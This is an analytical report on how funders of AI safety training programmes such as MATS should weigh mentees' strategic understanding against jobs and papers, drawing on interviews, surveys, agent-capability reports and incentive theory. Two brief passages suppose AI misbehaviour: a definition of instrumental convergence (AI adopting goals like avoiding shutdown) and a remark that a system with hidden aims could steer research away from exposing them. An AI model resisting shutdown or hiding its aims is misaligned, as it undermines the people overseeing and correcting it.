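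The same participant recalled that people with a strong conviction about existential risk had been exceptions in both cohorts, which fits poorly with a steep decline between them. Members of the fourth cohort also had to take an online course on the fundamentals of AI safety before they arrived, while members of the eighth did not. Another commenter guessed that the earliest cohorts had attracted people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and that fewer of them were left each time MATS recruited again. Either change could account for some loss of understanding, even if funders had never counted jobs.

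The nearest thing to a measurement is a survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience and received 111 responses. Of the respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that capable AI systems with very different aims would adopt some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. (Field's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as only 21 per cent, which is inconsistent with this figure.) Many of those invited had written papers for a leading machine-learning conference, so it is possible to publish in the field without knowing a standard argument about its dangers. But most respondents were not working on AI safety.

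The survey's safety researchers rated themselves more familiar with a list of safety terms. This is weak evidence against Banerjee, because most of them came through ERA, one of the five programmes whose fellows he had talked to. There were only about ten of them, however, and a fellow who knows the term "instrumental convergence" well may still be unable to defend the idea against an objection.

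The premise, as worded, is only that programmes can produce jobs and papers without understanding, and a few examples would establish that. A funder deciding what to reward needs to know how often this happens, and neither the anecdotes nor the survey can tell them. Placement figures can't either. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* points out that someone who looks successful on the usual metrics may be in a role that fits them poorly, or may soon burn out.

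### What MATS had already tried

Leventov's letter is a warning about judging programmes from outside. He argued that university students learn good scientific judgement from their advisers over several years, but that a programme lasting a few months has to teach it directly. He then reviewed the seminars MATS had given its previous cohort and found almost nothing on methodology or strategy, apart from a debate about how much to invest in interpretability and a session on technical writing.

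MATS replied that it had run several research strategy workshops that winter and that staff regularly gave mentees one-to-one help with strategy. Its curriculum aimed at breadth, depth and originality, which included identifying threat models and reasoning backwards from them to a piece of research. Leventov answered that MATS had apparently been doing most of what he was suggesting, though this had not been visible from outside.

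The reply describes what MATS offered in early 2023, not what anyone learned from it, and Kidd has since said that such workshops drew little interest. One commenter suspected that mentees stay away because they are competing for money to extend their fellowships. Kidd agreed that they compete, but said the pressure might not be very great because MATS had accepted 75 per cent of mentees in the latest programme for a six-month extension. If he's right, mentees may avoid strategy workshops because they would rather do experiments, and most places at any extra workshops a funder paid for would go unfilled.

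Banerjee takes seriously the possibility that people learn better by running experiments. Someone who works closely with a good mentor and hits enough dead ends may develop a threat model in the process, and he thinks many researchers gained their best intuitions this way. He would probably prefer a fellowship that pushes people to produce something to one that produces 30 deeply confused people and no papers. He wants more balance, which is a much weaker demand than a rule that could make a programme lose its grant.

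### Curiosity about intelligence

In the same discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Richard Ngo, a researcher who has mentored at MATS, said he is more interested in people who want to understand very deeply how intelligence works, whether in the abstract or in neural networks. He was not very convinced that caring about existential risk is a key measure of a technical researcher. He thinks this concern is sometimes a good proxy for curiosity about intelligence, but that people shouldn't confuse the two.

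Ngo didn't see much of this curiosity at MATS either. When he walked around a recent display of its projects, a large majority struck him as shallow investigations. He admits that he only skimmed them and that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months. His own internship in 2017, under the researcher Owain Evans, consisted of sitting around and thinking about AI safety for about three months. He produced some blog posts but nothing that would have impressed an employer. He believes the internship helped push him towards thinking more deeply later on, but finds it hard to say how much.

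An internship like that would look like a failure in any report to a funder. Ngo thinks mentees face a difficulty too, because a mentor may want them to spend the time thinking carefully, but their careers will benefit most from a project they can show to people. So for his latest cohort, he picked mentees who seemed happy to sit and think without feeling much pressure to produce anything. One person with no PhD or coding skills, who had considered applying to MATS, complained that mentors like this were incredibly difficult to find and that most seemed to have a very specific hypothesis they wanted to test.

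Habryka's disagreement with Ngo turned out to be fairly small. He agrees that people can often learn research taste on the job, but he is very pessimistic about recruiting people who don't seem to care about existential risk. He said he had been thinking partly of hiring at Lightcone, the organisation he runs, where he wants staff who share its mission. He felt much less strongly about the field as a whole, and could imagine being excited about a programme like MATS devoted to understanding the nature of intelligence.

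Ngo's view would change what a funder looks for in an assessment. A mentee could be fascinated by how neural networks come to have goals, and likely to discover something important about it, while having only a vague idea of how a catastrophe might unfold. A test of conceptual understanding, as defined at the start of this report, would not show that mentee's promise.

### Who rewards understanding

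The employers with the most money mostly want people who are good at machine learning. Habryka expects this to put any programme that people treat as a hiring pipeline under great pressure to produce "line-worker talent", even if the field has a greater need for people who can lead. After interviewing employers and funders, MATS Research recommended six steps to field-builders, including placing people directly in policy work and giving them access to production codebases. Both would mainly give mentees practical experience.

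Mentors may not correct for this, because they have a project to finish and will favour the applicant most likely to finish it. A funder can care more about what that person does over the following ten years. Banerjee thinks employers with good hiring practices would also value a better understanding of alignment, but he suspects it is hard to screen for.

*Why I funded PIBBSS*, by somebody at MATS, explains a grant to a programme that supports a wide range of speculative research. The donor hoped for more "Connectors", researchers who link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start a new line of research. Connectors often take years to develop and are in little demand on the AI safety job market, but the donor thinks they can have an outsized influence on the field. A funder who counted placements after one year would rate such a programme badly. The grant shows that a funder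 can ignore the job market, but not that one can reward understanding itself, because the donor's case rests on the value of neglected research and not on an assessment of what PIBBSS fellows understand.

There is also an economic argument, since money for AI safety is scarce and the leading AI companies are extremely rich. One commenter on Kidd's post imagined a sceptic asking why charitable money should help those companies recruit and train staff. If they would have trained the same engineers anyway, the funder has bought very little, and would do better to pay for the kind of judgement that companies don't teach. Kidd's figures weaken this objection, because they imply that roughly 58 per cent of MATS alumni do safety work outside for-profit companies, and many of their employers are presumably too small to train their own researchers.

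The same commenter gave a reason to doubt that funders would use their freedom well. Safety nonprofits don't have customers, so they judge their success mainly by the reactions of funders, AI companies and fashionable people in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anyone who wants to grow a lot needs money from Coefficient Giving, whose outlook the commenter considers closely related to that of Anthropic, a leading AI company. Such a funder might not be impressed by a mentee who concluded, after hard thought, that Anthropic's approach was mistaken. This is one person's impression, but a funder would have to guard against this possible bias before trusting itself to reward independent thought.

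Funders may also fail to recognise good thinking about unfamiliar dangers. *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025) argues that researchers and funders are likely to overlook the same problems that leaders and policymakers find hard to see, and so neglect them. It also argues that solving the easily visible problems can do harm, because companies then deploy very powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to solve the rest. On that view, someone who could make an obscure danger clear would be worth more than several good engineers, but a funder would struggle to identify that person in advance.

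Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, currently has little need to assess what mentees understand. It already accepts applications from programmes that teach understanding, but *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, written by one of its staff, bases its main argument for such grants on evidence that deliberate efforts make a big difference to people's careers. That argument would be just as strong if the people whose careers changed had learned nothing about why AI is dangerous.

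### From the premises to a rule for grants

The critics ask for less than a new funding rule. Banerjee mostly gives advice to fellows. He also suggests that fellowship directors and research managers encourage each fellow to set a goal of reducing their own confusion, such as being able to explain one threat model to a smart outsider, alongside the usual research and networking goals. Leventov wrote to MATS, and Habryka and Gillen were arguing with its co-director.

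One commenter on a discussion of PhD funding comes closer. The commenter wants funders to declare that they are paying for new approaches to the core problems of alignment, and that journals, conferences and professors cannot judge success because no academic institution is devoted to those problems. This would free students from the usual measures, but the commenter doesn't suggest that funders test what the students understand. Someone with money to distribute replied that giving promising young researchers no-questions-asked stipends for one to three years was not obviously right if they lacked good mentors and useful feedback.

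The four premises also don't show that understanding should be a core criterion. If they are all true, understanding is valuable and too few people reward it, but a funder could respond by giving it some weight or by supporting a separate programme for people who want to think. To justify refusing a grant solely because a programme's mentees lack understanding, a supporter would have to add one of two claims. One is that research by people who don't understand its purpose is worth almost nothing, which is hard to believe of an engineer who builds tools for somebody with good judgement. The other is that grantmakers will forget about understanding whenever a programme has impressive placements, unless a rule makes them consider it. This is more plausible, given how Coefficient Giving explains its grants, but grantmakers might be able to change that habit without such a drastic rule.

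A supporter would also have to decide what mentees should understand, and the critics disagree about that. Habryka would ask mentees why AI might be an existential risk. Ngo would look for a desire to know how intelligence works, and Leventov for competence in the philosophy of science. Gillen would ask whether the mentee was working on a real problem in technical alignment, though he says he disagrees with most of the field about which problems those are. A programme could do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so a funder who made understanding decisive would first have to choose a standard.

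## Which researchers need strategic understanding, and when they can learn it

A funder could require strategic understanding only from mentees who will decide what other people work on. An engineer who builds monitoring tools to somebody else's plan would then count as a success if the tools were good, even if she couldn't say which catastrophe they might prevent. A future research lead would have to explain why a problem was worth a team's time. Habryka might accept this because somebody would still have to understand the danger, and Kidd because it leaves room for people who mainly run experiments. But it would work only if someone could tell early on which mentees will end up setting direction, or if the rest could learn strategy later.

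### The two-bucket model

*Two Buckets*, a short essay by an organiser of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, a local field-building group, sets out this position. The organiser complains that most people who decide their research is a dead end now carry on with it, whereas a few years ago they would have weighed up their options and tried to use their talents elsewhere. The organiser thinks this is because AI safety now has more money and attention but still little established research, so a few months on an easy problem gives a decent chance of a paper at a leading conference. The organiser has some sympathy for those who stay, since it is hard to leave a job just because you have stopped believing in it.

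The organiser then sorts the people a programme might want into two groups. People who "get it" have deep threat models, can move between research directions and can decide what to prioritise. One example is Hobbhahn, whose organisation, Apollo Research, split away from interpretability work, a decision the organiser approves of. "Cracked" people (slang for extremely skilled) are technically excellent but have no deep views on priorities and don't particularly want to develop any. A typical one is a computer science student bound for the trading firm Jane Street who learns that AI safety is an exciting problem and pays well. The organiser thinks Cambridge has hundreds of such students, whereas finding one future leader of the field would be an outstanding success.

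The organiser thinks people who get it should set the direction and the cracked should carry it out. The hub would give people who get it reading groups and fellowships with time to think. It would give hackathons, computing and concrete projects to the cracked, who "should not waste their time developing threat models". The organiser had been shocked to meet clever participants in expensive programmes who argued poorly for the value of their own work. Banerjee and Habryka treat similar observations as a sign that something has gone wrong, but the organiser now thinks this weakness is fine because those participants are among the cracked.

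This scheme doesn't fully answer the organiser's complaint. The researchers who keep publishing in dead ends are presumably often the highly skilled ones, and nobody would encourage them to ask whether their work matters. Somebody above them would have to notice the dead end and stop the work. A research lead at an organisation such as Apollo can do that, but a former fellow working alone on a grant has no research lead.

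The organiser wrote the essay in a hurry for a writing group and added several doubts in the notes. The field may already have enough people with good threat models and mainly need skilled people to work on the right things, and the organiser finds it "suspiciously convenient" that people divide so neatly. The organiser also suggests that participants who don't yet know why their work is worthwhile will find out over time. This is consistent with the claim that nobody can "philosophise them into good strategic takes" if participants learn from experience what they can't learn from discussion.

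A reader who liked the essay replied that the division is less sharp and that technical people should spend some time on threat models and strategy. The reader suspected that some people in technical work have a talent for strategy without realising it. If so, a programme that never asks its engineers about strategy won't find them. This is a reason to ask every mentee about strategy, even if the funder intends to judge only some of them by their answers.

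The organiser applies the model only to technical work. People in policy need to understand the dangers and also know how to navigate institutions, build coalitions and win. Employers who spoke to MATS in late 2025 likewise said many technically strong candidates for governance jobs didn't understand how government works, including how Congress differs from the executive branch. They thought people learned much of this only by working in government. MATS interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical research, so this finding is weaker, but it suggests a good threat model would not be enough for a governance fellow.

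### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS divides researchers more finely. In the winter and spring of 2024 it interviewed 31 researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others about the people AI safety needed. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams (a username), Jones and colleagues, draws on these interviews to describe three types of researcher.

| Type | Main strength | How people develop it | When they become useful |
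|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Linking theory to experiments, and choosing research on the basis of original ideas about the problem | Wide reading and regular debate with other researchers | Often only after a long time |
| Iterator | Running many experiments quickly and learning from the results | Practice, along with discussion in the wider field | Early, on a team with plenty of experiments to run |
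| Amplifier | Managing people and projects, and communicating | Ordinary professional experience | Early, even with little previous exposure to AI safety |

Few people fit one type exactly, and researchers' abilities tend to converge as they gain experience. Still, Connectors match the people who "get it" fairly well, and inexperienced Iterators match those who are "cracked".

The two-bucket model leaves out amplifiers, though they can have a large influence on the field's direction. According to yams and colleagues, they staff most field-building organisations, including MATS, and don't often generate research ideas of their own. But a programme's staff have to choose its mentors, or choose the experts who advise on them. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Habryka said MATS's biggest problem was that almost nobody on its staff is a great researcher, which makes the programme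 harder to steer. Elsewhere in the discussion, Kidd argued that not every great researcher would make a great founder, and that people can do useful field-building without research skills. Even if he is right about research skills, the staff who pick mentors are choosing problems for a hundred people at a time, and a funder who expected strategic understanding only from research leads would overlook these staff.

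Few employers in 2024 wanted more Connectors. Small organisations usually form around one Connector's ideas, and that Connector wants help pursuing them. One interviewee told MATS that their organisation could use another "big ideas" person only if the ideas were really good, since plenty of people already had poor ones. Some growing organisations had noticed that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise, so they looked for colleagues who were easier to work with.

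MATS began this investigation to check a common claim that AI safety mainly lacks research leaders, and found it only partly true. Some medium-sized organisations did want more leaders, but even they often valued an ability to work with people more than original insight. This gives some support to the Cambridge organiser's suspicion that the field already has enough people with good threat models. However, the employers were describing their own vacancies, and an organisation built around one agenda is unlikely to advertise for someone who might conclude that the agenda is wrong, so the field could be short of such people without any employer noticing.

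MATS ended up with nearly a separate standard for each type of researcher. It decided to favour Iterators, whom it could identify, train and place fairly easily. For Connectors it wanted to be more of a residency than a bootcamp, and yams and colleagues thought that giving too much weight to a Connector's short-term output would be a disservice to that person's development. A funder who counted every mentee's papers after a year would give that output too much weight.

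In the 23 interviews in late 2025, employers still preferred Iterators for current vacancies. But MATS concluded that research taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate, and most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS said it hadn't expressly assessed this but thought the types remained sound. It added that AI companies still want Iterators but are starting to look for a mixture of Iterator and Connector, or at least Iterators with extreme research taste.

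If employers do begin to hire that way, it becomes harder to argue that experimenters don't need strategic understanding, because the same person will choose the experiments and run them. But employers could be satisfied with less understanding than the critics want. A company that has already settled on a line of research might be happy with someone who chooses experiments very well within it, even if that line has no bearing on catastrophe.

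### Learning strategy on the job

Setting different standards for different roles would be simpler if people stayed in one role, but MATS expects many to change. It favours Iterators partly because experienced ones often do well in jobs meant for Connectors. An engineer who needs no threat model during her fellowship may be choosing problems for a team five years later. A funder who doesn't require her to learn strategy during the fellowship is relying on her to learn it before then.

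Habryka and, by Kidd's account, many good mentors think that people can often learn strategic understanding. yams and colleagues describe how this might happen. A new Iterator works on something because other people have called it useful, and picks a lot of easy problems. After many experiments, she can predict how the next one will turn out and gets better at choosing which to run. Some people develop quickly this way, while others never lead a team.

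That is a believable account of how someone learns to choose experiments, because she can correct her guesses with each result. But she can't learn from an experiment that she was wrong about which research makes a catastrophe less likely, so she could become very good at choosing experiments without getting any better at judging that. The people MATS interviewed similarly thought that Connectors' conceptual skills don't fully mature through study and experiments alone, and that Connectors also need people who will regularly argue with them. Presumably an Iterator who wants to take on a Connector's job needs the same, and she is much more likely to get it at an organisation whose staff argue about strategy over lunch than at one that gives her a list of experiments.

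Neel Nanda, a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, argued that people should usually get some experience in the field before they start an organisation, because founders have no mentor to defer to and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. Kidd replied with Nanda's own career as an example of learning by doing. He said that Nanda had relatively few papers and no significant mentoring experience when MATS first approached him as a possible mentor, and had since become one of the most influential mentors in the field. The example shows that an early bet can pay off, but Kidd chose it after he knew how it had turned out, and it concerns mentoring more than strategy.

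A fellowship is much shorter than a job. MATS's own figures lend some support to Banerjee's complaint that 8 to 12 weeks on a mentor's agenda leaves no room to question it. In its winter 2023–24 programme, the research phase lasted about ten weeks and the median mentee reported communicating with their mentor for two hours a week, or roughly 20 hours in all. Most often the mentor shaped the mentee's choice of project, and some mentors assigned a topic. Kidd's idea of an apprenticeship, in which a mentor passes on knowledge that is hard to write down, seems to need more than 20 hours. When MATS published its figures, it had accepted 72 per cent of the 50 mentees who applied to stay for another three and a half months, but they would meet their mentors less often during that time.

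MATS doesn't claim to teach very much in three months. yams and colleagues write that people usually need years to develop the skills the field wants, so the programme relies heavily on choosing applicants who are already "90 percent of the way there". Employers told MATS in late 2025 that three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. If employers can't tell the two apart in that time, they would hardly notice whether the fellowship had made someone more independent.

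On a ten-point scale, the average mentee in the winter 2023–24 cohort reported improving by 1.9 points in breadth of knowledge, 1.5 in technical depth, 1.4 in research taste, and 1.3 in constructing a theory of change (an account of how a piece of work would lead to the result one wants). People tend to be generous about a programme they have just enjoyed, and MATS had no comparison group, so the order of these figures is probably more informative than their size. The order suggests that mentees learned somewhat more about the field than about what to do in it.

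MATS has tried to teach strategy directly. It required mentees in its third cohort to attend seminars and to read and discuss an introductory AI safety curriculum. They valued both less than later cohorts valued similar optional material. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS held seven weekly discussions on questions such as how hard alignment is and how to prioritise safety research, which mentees attended unless they opted out. The median mentee went to four. About half of mentees would have preferred fewer discussions and another 6 per cent would have preferred many fewer, so MATS planned to make them opt-in.

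Going to four discussions out of seven while trying to finish a project in ten weeks isn't a sign of indifference. Attendance at MATS's seminars also declined as each programme went on, partly because mentees prioritised their research and partly, yams and colleagues think, because they had made friends by then and no longer needed the events for company. MATS concluded that mentees know what is best for them. That is reasonable for choosing between two technical talks, but less so for strategy, because someone who has never examined the reasons for a project is badly placed to judge whether an hour spent doing so would be worthwhile.

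MATS also built strategy into the research itself. Halfway through the same programme, every mentee had to write a research plan that named a threat model, a theory of change and a project to carry it out. Many reused parts of the plan when they applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for money to continue. This makes the exercise more promising than another discussion group, because mentees don't have to take time away from their careers to do it. But it comes late. A mentee who is five weeks into a project that a mentor shaped will be tempted to look for a threat model that justifies the project.

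Ngo's 2017 internship was about as long as a MATS fellowship, but he was free to spend it thinking. He benefited modestly, which suggests that following a mentor's agenda may be a bigger obstacle to strategic understanding than a short programme.

The end of a fellowship therefore seems too early to expect most Iterators to have gained much strategic understanding. A funder could more fairly expect it some years later, if the Iterators have had colleagues to argue with. Connectors are different because they choose experiments based on their own ideas about the problem. If someone thought to be a Connector finishes a fellowship with no ideas about what is worth doing, probably either the fellowship was wrong for them or they aren't a Connector.

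### AI agents and the value of judgement

All of this assumes that the field will keep needing people to run experiments, but the employers MATS interviewed expect AI to take over much of that work soon. Some of the best evidence of how far this has gone comes from OpenAI, where researchers now hand a great deal of work to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures where agents speed up the company's research and where their performance is uneven. Without human intervention, agents completed 46 per cent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Part of the gain may come from researchers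 getting better at choosing what to delegate. Results also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

People still made most of the decisions. In a September report under the same main title, OpenAI wrote that its staff set research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced. This may partly reflect which work researchers prefer to keep for themselves. But OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report also criticised the agents' research judgement. When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, they credited those ideas to people.

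METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has tested judgement more directly. In the title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR also says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is ordinary work for a safety researcher, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

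The usual argument for teaching strategy now is that if agents can run experiments but can't tell which are worth running, people who can tell should become more valuable. Kidd expects roughly this. He also thinks better agents could produce a surge in Connectors, whose theoretical ideas would become easier to test.

But strategic understanding is only one of several kinds of judgement that become scarcer when execution gets easier. The engineers described in MATS's interviews needed to recognise bad code. Senior engineers noticed and corrected an agent's poor designs, while junior ones often accepted the output and built systems that somebody later had to rewrite. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a similar shift among academics, from writing code to verifying results. An engineer can be excellent at checking an agent's work without having a threat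 model. A funder who expects agents to improve therefore has a strong reason to train people who can do such checking, and a somewhat weaker one to insist that they all understand how a catastrophe might happen.

Research execution may also keep needing human labour for longer than forecasts suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that agents complete reliably inside OpenAI with extrapolations from METR's tests. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times as long as the real ones. OpenAI also found that, over six months in 2026, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. Good Iterators may therefore have work for some time.

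The more serious objection is that AI may acquire judgement too. On METR's evaluation-design task, the newest models are "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier they were clearly below it. That bar must be lower than usefulness, given the opinion METR's staff have of the results. OpenAI's researchers had attributed the ideas behind one model to people, but they credited the company's coding agent, Codex, with helping to generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. It found that they often ask ChatGPT to propose what to investigate when they are exploring research directions. When they are developing a specific question, they usually supply the idea themselves and ask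 for help in refining it.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says that it could also do safety research. Someone who starts a fellowship in early 2027 would have about a year before then. If OpenAI meets its target and the system has good judgement, a long education in research strategy will have been a poor use of time, although so will an education in running experiments.

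Judgement about AI safety may be among the last things agents learn. AI companies have made rapid progress in mathematics and coding partly because a computer can check the answers during training. Training a system to choose a research direction is much harder, and it is particularly hard to check whether a line of research reduces the risk of catastrophe. But people also learn from feedback and get equally little of it here, so an agent might overtake them without being very good. Even then, some people would have to decide whether to follow its advice, and they would need reasons of their own, because a system with hidden aims could recommend research that was unlikely to expose those aims.

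Agents could also disrupt how Iterators learn strategy at work. If organisations stop hiring juniors to run routine experiments, fewer people will get the years of practice that are supposed to give Iterators research taste. Alternatively, a novice with a team of agents might run a year's worth of experiments in a month and learn faster which ones succeed. But nobody senior would be choosing her problems, so she would need some strategic understanding from the start.

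## Whether outcomes keep their meaning once money depends on them

A funder who accepts that some mentees need strategic understanding could still leave programmes to teach it and judge them by jobs and papers, because good programmes presumably produce more of both. But a programme whose grant depends on these counts can also raise them without improving, and the counts may then no longer identify the best programmes.

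Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them to control something. The psychologist Donald Campbell made much the same point about social statistics in the 1970s, and added that using a statistic to make decisions distorts the activity it measures as well as the statistic itself. A programme funded according to how many mentees find jobs might start counting three-month contracts as jobs, which would give its funder less information but leave the mentees no worse off. It might also drop its reading group because reading groups don't get anyone hired, and that would harm the mentees as well.

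Both laws describe a tendency but not its size. Universities still learn something from exam grades despite decades of cramming. The amount of damage depends largely on whether work a funder can count takes time away from work it can't.

### A programme with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could pay for results. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. (In 1989 a geography teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her pupils answers to the state test to improve her own rating.)

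In the model, an employer hires a worker to do several tasks, and the worker decides how much effort to give each one. The employer can't see the effort, only a measure of each result that includes some random error, and pays a fixed sum plus a commission on each measure. In the version that matters here, the burden of effort on the worker depends only on the total, so moving an hour from one task to another makes the work no harder. The employer wants the commissions that maximise the value of the work minus the pay needed to compensate the worker for the effort and for having an uncertain income.

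Such a worker will divide her effort between two tasks only if an hour on each earns the same commission. Otherwise she will do only the one that pays more. An employer can't pay a commission on a task he can't measure, so the worker will do some of it only if the other task earns no commission either. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, a fixed wage beats any commission, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. They assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and will divide it as the employer asks.

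The same reasoning applies to a fellowship. Suppose a programme divides 12 weeks between project output (a weeks) and understanding (b weeks), and its true value is √(ab), so neither is any use without the other. The funder can't see the true value and rewards the programme according to a score, a + wb, where w is the weight on understanding.

| Weeks on output | Weeks on understanding | True value | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 1.5 |
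|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 9 | 3 | 5.2 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 16.5 |
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 18 |

The programme scores best by spending every week on output if understanding has a weight below 1, and every week on understanding if the weight is above 1. Its true value is zero either way. At exactly 1, every split scores 12, so the programme has no reason to prefer an even one. A funder could choose that weight only by luck, because nobody knows how to measure understanding and output in the same units. A funder worried about shallow mentees might therefore set the weight too high and pay for the 30 deeply confused people without papers whom Banerjee wouldn't want either.

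The jump from one extreme to the other happens because the score gives every extra week on a goal the same credit, whereas in real programmes each extra week adds less than the one before. If the score were √a + w√b, a weight of only 0.5 would lead the programme to spend 9.6 weeks on output and 2.4 on understanding, for a true value of 4.8, or 80 per cent of the maximum. A modest weight would then achieve most of the possible value, which favours treating understanding as one consideration among many rather than as a core criterion.

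The example also assumes that mentees learn nothing about the problem from working on a project, which people in the field dispute. Suppose a week of project work teaches a third as much as a week set aside for understanding. A programme that spends all 12 weeks on output is then worth 6.9, while the best split, nine weeks on output and three on understanding, is worth 7.3. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar conclusion about teachers. They find that the case for rewarding test scores is stronger the more that teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking. So if mentees develop threat models by running experiments, as Banerjee thinks possible, rewarding output does little harm. But a third may be too generous, since people seem to learn more from experiments about which experiments will work than about which ones matter.

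Random error in the measures is another reason to keep rewards small. When a worker's pay depends on an unreliable measure, her employer has to pay her extra to accept the risk. In the model, this cost grows with the square of the commission and in proportion to the variance of the error. If a funder can assess understanding only crudely, a large reward for it would make a programme's survival depend heavily on luck, so the funder should keep that reward small. It must then keep the reward for output small too, or the programme will spend every week on output. Small rewards for both tasks permit the even split, which is worth 6 minus a little for the risk, whereas a large reward for output alone produces nothing of value.

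When nobody can measure understanding at all, both rewards fall to zero and the best contract is a fixed wage, which for a training programme means a grant that doesn't depend on results. The usual argument against counting papers therefore supports long-term, unconditional funding at least as strongly as it supports a new criterion.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving hard-to-measure tasks to one worker and easily measured tasks to another, and paying strong commissions only to the second. A funder could likewise pay one programme by results to train experimenters and give another a flat grant to let people think. Together they would supply 12 weeks of output and 12 of understanding. If the thinkers can direct the experimenters, the pair is worth √(12 × 12), or 12, the same as two programmes that each split their time evenly; if they can't, it is worth nothing. The Cambridge organiser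 who wants people who "get it" to direct people who are "cracked" is counting on the thinkers being able to do this. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to separate tasks in this way.

### What the model leaves out

The worker in these examples cares about pay and effort but not about how the work turns out. People who run AI safety programmes mostly took the job because they want to prevent a catastrophe. Holmstrom and Milgrom note in passing that if employer and worker share an objective, the employer gets the best possible result by paying no commission. A director who agrees with the funder about what mentees need would choose the even split without being rewarded for it, and might stay close to it even when a different split would score higher.

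This weakens the case for a new criterion but leaves two difficulties. First, directors may care about the goal and still disagree with the funder about how to reach it. Kidd, for example, thinks it is good that MATS fellows now spend more of their time on experiments, and would presumably use an unconditional grant to continue that. Second, renewal changes which directors are left. If some directors try to raise their programmes' scores while others ignore them, and the funder renews the programmes that score highest, the directors who ignored the scores will be out of work after a round or two, however much they cared about the goal.

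A renewal decision also differs from a commission because a programme either gets the money or doesn't. If the director of a twelve-week programme knew that six weeks of work would produce enough output to keep the grant, they could spend the other six on understanding without risking it. Coefficient Giving's careers team has used a fixed bar for career transitions. But directors of AI safety programmes don't know their bar, so a cautious director will aim well above it. Publishing the bar would be an easy way to reduce the pressure to produce output, at least until programmes began to compete for a limited budget.

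### Evidence from professors and biologists

Nobody has tested any of this on AI safety programmes, but *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) examines whether teachers who get good results also produce lasting learning. It uses records of 10,534 students and 421 faculty members at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses. The main results come from introductory calculus, where every class followed the same syllabus and sat the same exams. Each professor marked one question for every student in the course, so a lenient professor could not give his own students an advantage. All students, including humanities students, then had to take further courses that relied on calculus.

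Professors whose students did better in calculus tended to have students who did worse in later courses. Carrell and West ranked professors on both measures and found a correlation of −0.68 between the rankings. Senior professors' students did worse than junior lecturers' students in the introductory course but better in later ones. Students gave higher evaluations to professors who raised their current grades. The professor who ranked last for later learning ranked sixth in the evaluations and seventh for calculus results.

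The −0.68 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the covariance behind it was small and statistically insignificant. It is safer to conclude that the short-term measure failed to identify the best teachers than that it reliably identified the worst. The effects on students were also small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised grades by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation on either measure. Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause, but they point out that the professors saw each exam in advance and could have taught to it.

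Carrell and West didn't vary what the professors were paid for, so their results show that a short-term measure can mislead, but not that attaching money to it makes it more misleading. For AI safety, the result counts against relying on what mentees say about a programme as they leave it, and perhaps against counting papers finished in its last week. It doesn't favour testing understanding over counting outcomes, because the measure Carrell and West trust is also a set of exam results, taken later. The equivalent for a fellowship would be a record of how its alumni's research was going two or three years on, but AI safety has no compulsory second course in which every alumnus gets a mark.

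*Incentives and Creativity*, a working paper by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009, revised 2011), is closer to the funder's problem because it compares two ways of funding research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appoints biologists for about five years, lets them change direction, and reviews them leniently the first time. It gives anyone it drops two more years of money while they look for other funding. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically funds a specific project for three to five years and is much less forgiving at renewal.

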